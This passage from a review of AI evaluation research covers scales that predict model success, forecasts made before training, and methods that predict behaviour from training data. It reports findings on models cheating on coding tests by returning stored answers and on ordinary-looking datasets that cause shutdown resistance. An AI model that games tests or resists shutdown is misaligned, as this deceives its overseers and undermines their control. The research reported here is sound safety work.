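These assessors work from the wording of the question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, work from what the question demands. They wrote 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as social science, and sources of difficulty such as the sheer length of a task. A level of 0 means that a question makes no demand of that kind, and the written descriptions go up to "5 or above". The method then has three steps:

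1. A language model uses the written descriptions to rate each question on every scale.
2. The model under study answers the questions. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
3. An assessor learns from these results how the demands of a question affect the model's chance of success, and predicts its results on new questions.

For example, suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. The developer can also see from this which ability to improve.

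Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models. They paired random questions that a model got right with random ones that it got wrong, and measured how often the assessor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing would score 0.5. The assessor scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 when entire benchmarks were left out. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question's text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks.

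The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates on average, typically differing by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. The procedure meets most of the requirements one could set for a structured method. Others can follow it, it beats simple alternatives, and Zhou and colleagues tested it on kinds of question they had kept out of its training.

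The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which answered 84 percent of the questions correctly. On new benchmarks, predictions worsened more for reasoning models like o1 than for other models, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's models are much stronger, so an assessor for them would need many harder questions. The scales have no fixed upper limit, so they can rate such questions.

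*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well a model will perform before a developer fully trains it. The program combines a description of the training data with measurements from a short standard trial run. Over more than 1,300 training runs with one model from Alibaba's Qwen family, it predicted performance better than extending the early part of the learning curve did.

None of these predictions specifies how the model will succeed. An assessor trained on programs that passed their tests will count a program that returns stored answers as a success. A developer could then accurately forecast the pass rate of a model that passes by cheating.

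*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a co-author of the scales, says that a future version could cover what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do. A scale for cheating might rate each task by how strongly it tempts a model to cheat, and each model by how much temptation it takes before it cheats. Rating the tasks would be difficult, because in Vaid's experiments adding a single sentence greatly changed how often agents cheated on the same task.

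### Predicting conduct from training data

Training a language model on one subject can change its behaviour in others. For example, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved on other tasks. Developers would like to find such side effects by examining the training data before using it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, attempt this with the model's internal states. They run the untrained model on the examples in a dataset and average its internal state at the end of each example. They then ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its state as it answers:

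new state = ordinary state + α × average state for the dataset

The number α sets the strength of the effect. If the model now outputs "panda" more often, the method predicts that training on the data will make it prefer pandas. The team tested this on four datasets that shift a model's preferences despite appearing unrelated to them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
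|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 percent | 25.8 percent | 30.0 percent |
| The UK | 5.4 percent | 13.0 percent | 11.2 percent |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 percent | 22.0 percent | 98.4 percent |
| New York City | 75.8 percent | 83.0 percent | 3.4 percent |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The method predicted a modest rise for Reagan, but the model came to name him almost every time. For New York, the method predicted a rise, but the preference nearly disappeared. Searching the data for keywords, or asking GPT-4o to judge it, gave no warning in any of the four cases.

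The close results are also less impressive than they look, because the team tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. For Reagan, using 128 examples, the predicted rate was 18.2 percent at a strength of 1, 20.0 percent at 2 and 11.6 percent at 3. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which prediction to trust.

In a second test, the team predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. The method correctly predicted a small rise each time, and its estimates were off by 4.0 percentage points on average. But guessing that the rate would stay at its starting value of 40.75 percent would have been off by only 4.2 points.

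People and language models can also read the data and predict its effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues tested this in November in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). They had collected datasets that look ordinary but cause unrelated changes in behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. In 63 percent of trials on 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time on the same datasets. Larger models were not reliably better.

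The team had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so both the researchers and the language model would probably do better on a typical dataset. The 86 percent is good evidence that training data contain usable clues about later behaviour, even where experts can barely see them. But a random guess would be right half the time in this test, and a developer with a new dataset has no short list of possible side effects to choose from. Predicting that a behaviour will become more common is also different from predicting how common it will be. A developer might decide differently about a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent than about a rise from 1 percent to 98 percent.

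Both studies used fixed sets of examples, which a developer can read before training starts. Training on a hand-written reward has no such set, because the agent produces its own attempts as it learns and the reward determines which it repeats. A developer could pause the training, collect the attempts that have earned the most reward so far and ask a language model what habits the agent will learn from them. By then the agent may already have learned some of those habits, and the collection cannot include the attempts it will make later, as it becomes more capable.
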